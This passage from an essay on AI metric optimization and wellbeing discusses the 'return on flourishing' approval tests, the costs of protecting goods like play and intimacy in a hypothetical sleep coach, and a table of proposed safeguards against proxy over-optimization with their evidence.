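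A sum can hide a loss. With equal weights, a gain of 6 points in emotional wellbeing outweighs a loss of 5 in relational wellbeing. Ruan and colleagues therefore recommend approving a system only if it passes five tests:

- The total return is positive compared with what would have happened without the system.
- No important dimension falls below an agreed minimum.
- No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
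- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
- The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

They add that the company deploying the system shouldn't set the minimums alone, and that the score should inform decisions rather than act as an automatic reward.

In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers have less autonomy and talk less with their teams. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the five tests, the company would have to redesign the work, for instance by keeping people in teams, and evaluate it again.

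These safeguards would help intimacy more than play or humor, because the relational dimension covers friendship and contact, but none of the six dimensions is devoted to play or humor. In the four-good example, setting a minimum of 5 for intimacy but none for play would leave the user with no play and a total of 17.2. Minimums also bring back the original problem, because enforcing one for team interaction requires measuring it, and managers could raise the number by scheduling more meetings.

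*Positive Alignment* would let users name the goods that the metrics miss, though they might name the wrong ones or none at all. Return on flourishing would protect people who never change their settings, but only for the goods on its list.

### What protection costs

Holding play and intimacy at 6 gives the user 7.5 units of steps and sleep in total, compared with 10 at the best possible state. That loss may be acceptable for a healthy person, but it could be too large for someone whose doctor has told him to walk more after a heart attack. A fixed level of protection can do more harm than the problem it solves. If steps and sleep are worth twice as much as play and intimacy, the protected coach ends with a total of 27.0, compared with 28.3 for the unprotected one.

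Designers would also have to decide which pleasures deserve protection. Poker with friends and an online slot machine are both games, and a designer who protects one and discourages the other is making a judgment about how people should live. That judgment may be right, but designers' tastes can easily influence it, as when the stereotype-challenging feed screened out posts that GPT-4o rated as frivolous. Protected time requires fewer such judgments because nobody has to approve what happens in it. Someone still has to choose the hours, and a protected Saturday evening doesn't help a nurse who works weekends.

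### Which measures researchers have tested

| Measure | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adding play to the score | A measure that stays accurate as a target | No known test for play |
| Private space and shared breaks at work | Control over rooms and schedules | A factory experiment and a call center study, neither of which counted jokes |
| Untracked time in health apps | Agreed hours that the app ignores | No known trial |
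| Stopping early | An estimate of how far the score is from the real goal | Proofs and simulations |
| Softened choice among answers | True ratings of a sample | Proofs and experiments with language models |
| Quantilization | A trusted collection of actions | Mainly proofs |
| Holding goods steady | A full list and their current levels | Proofs |
| Revising the goal | Frequent, honest reviews | Proofs |
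| Goals that users write | Users who know what they want | A test of publicly drafted principles, which looked at bias and performance |
| Return on flourishing | Measures and minimums for each dimension | No field trial |

Untracked time would be among the cheapest protections to test. A company running the sleep coach trial could add a group whose coach ignores Friday and Saturday nights but otherwise tunes as often as the coach in one of the other groups. Comparing the two groups would show how many more hours people with untracked nights spent with friends and how much sleep they lost.
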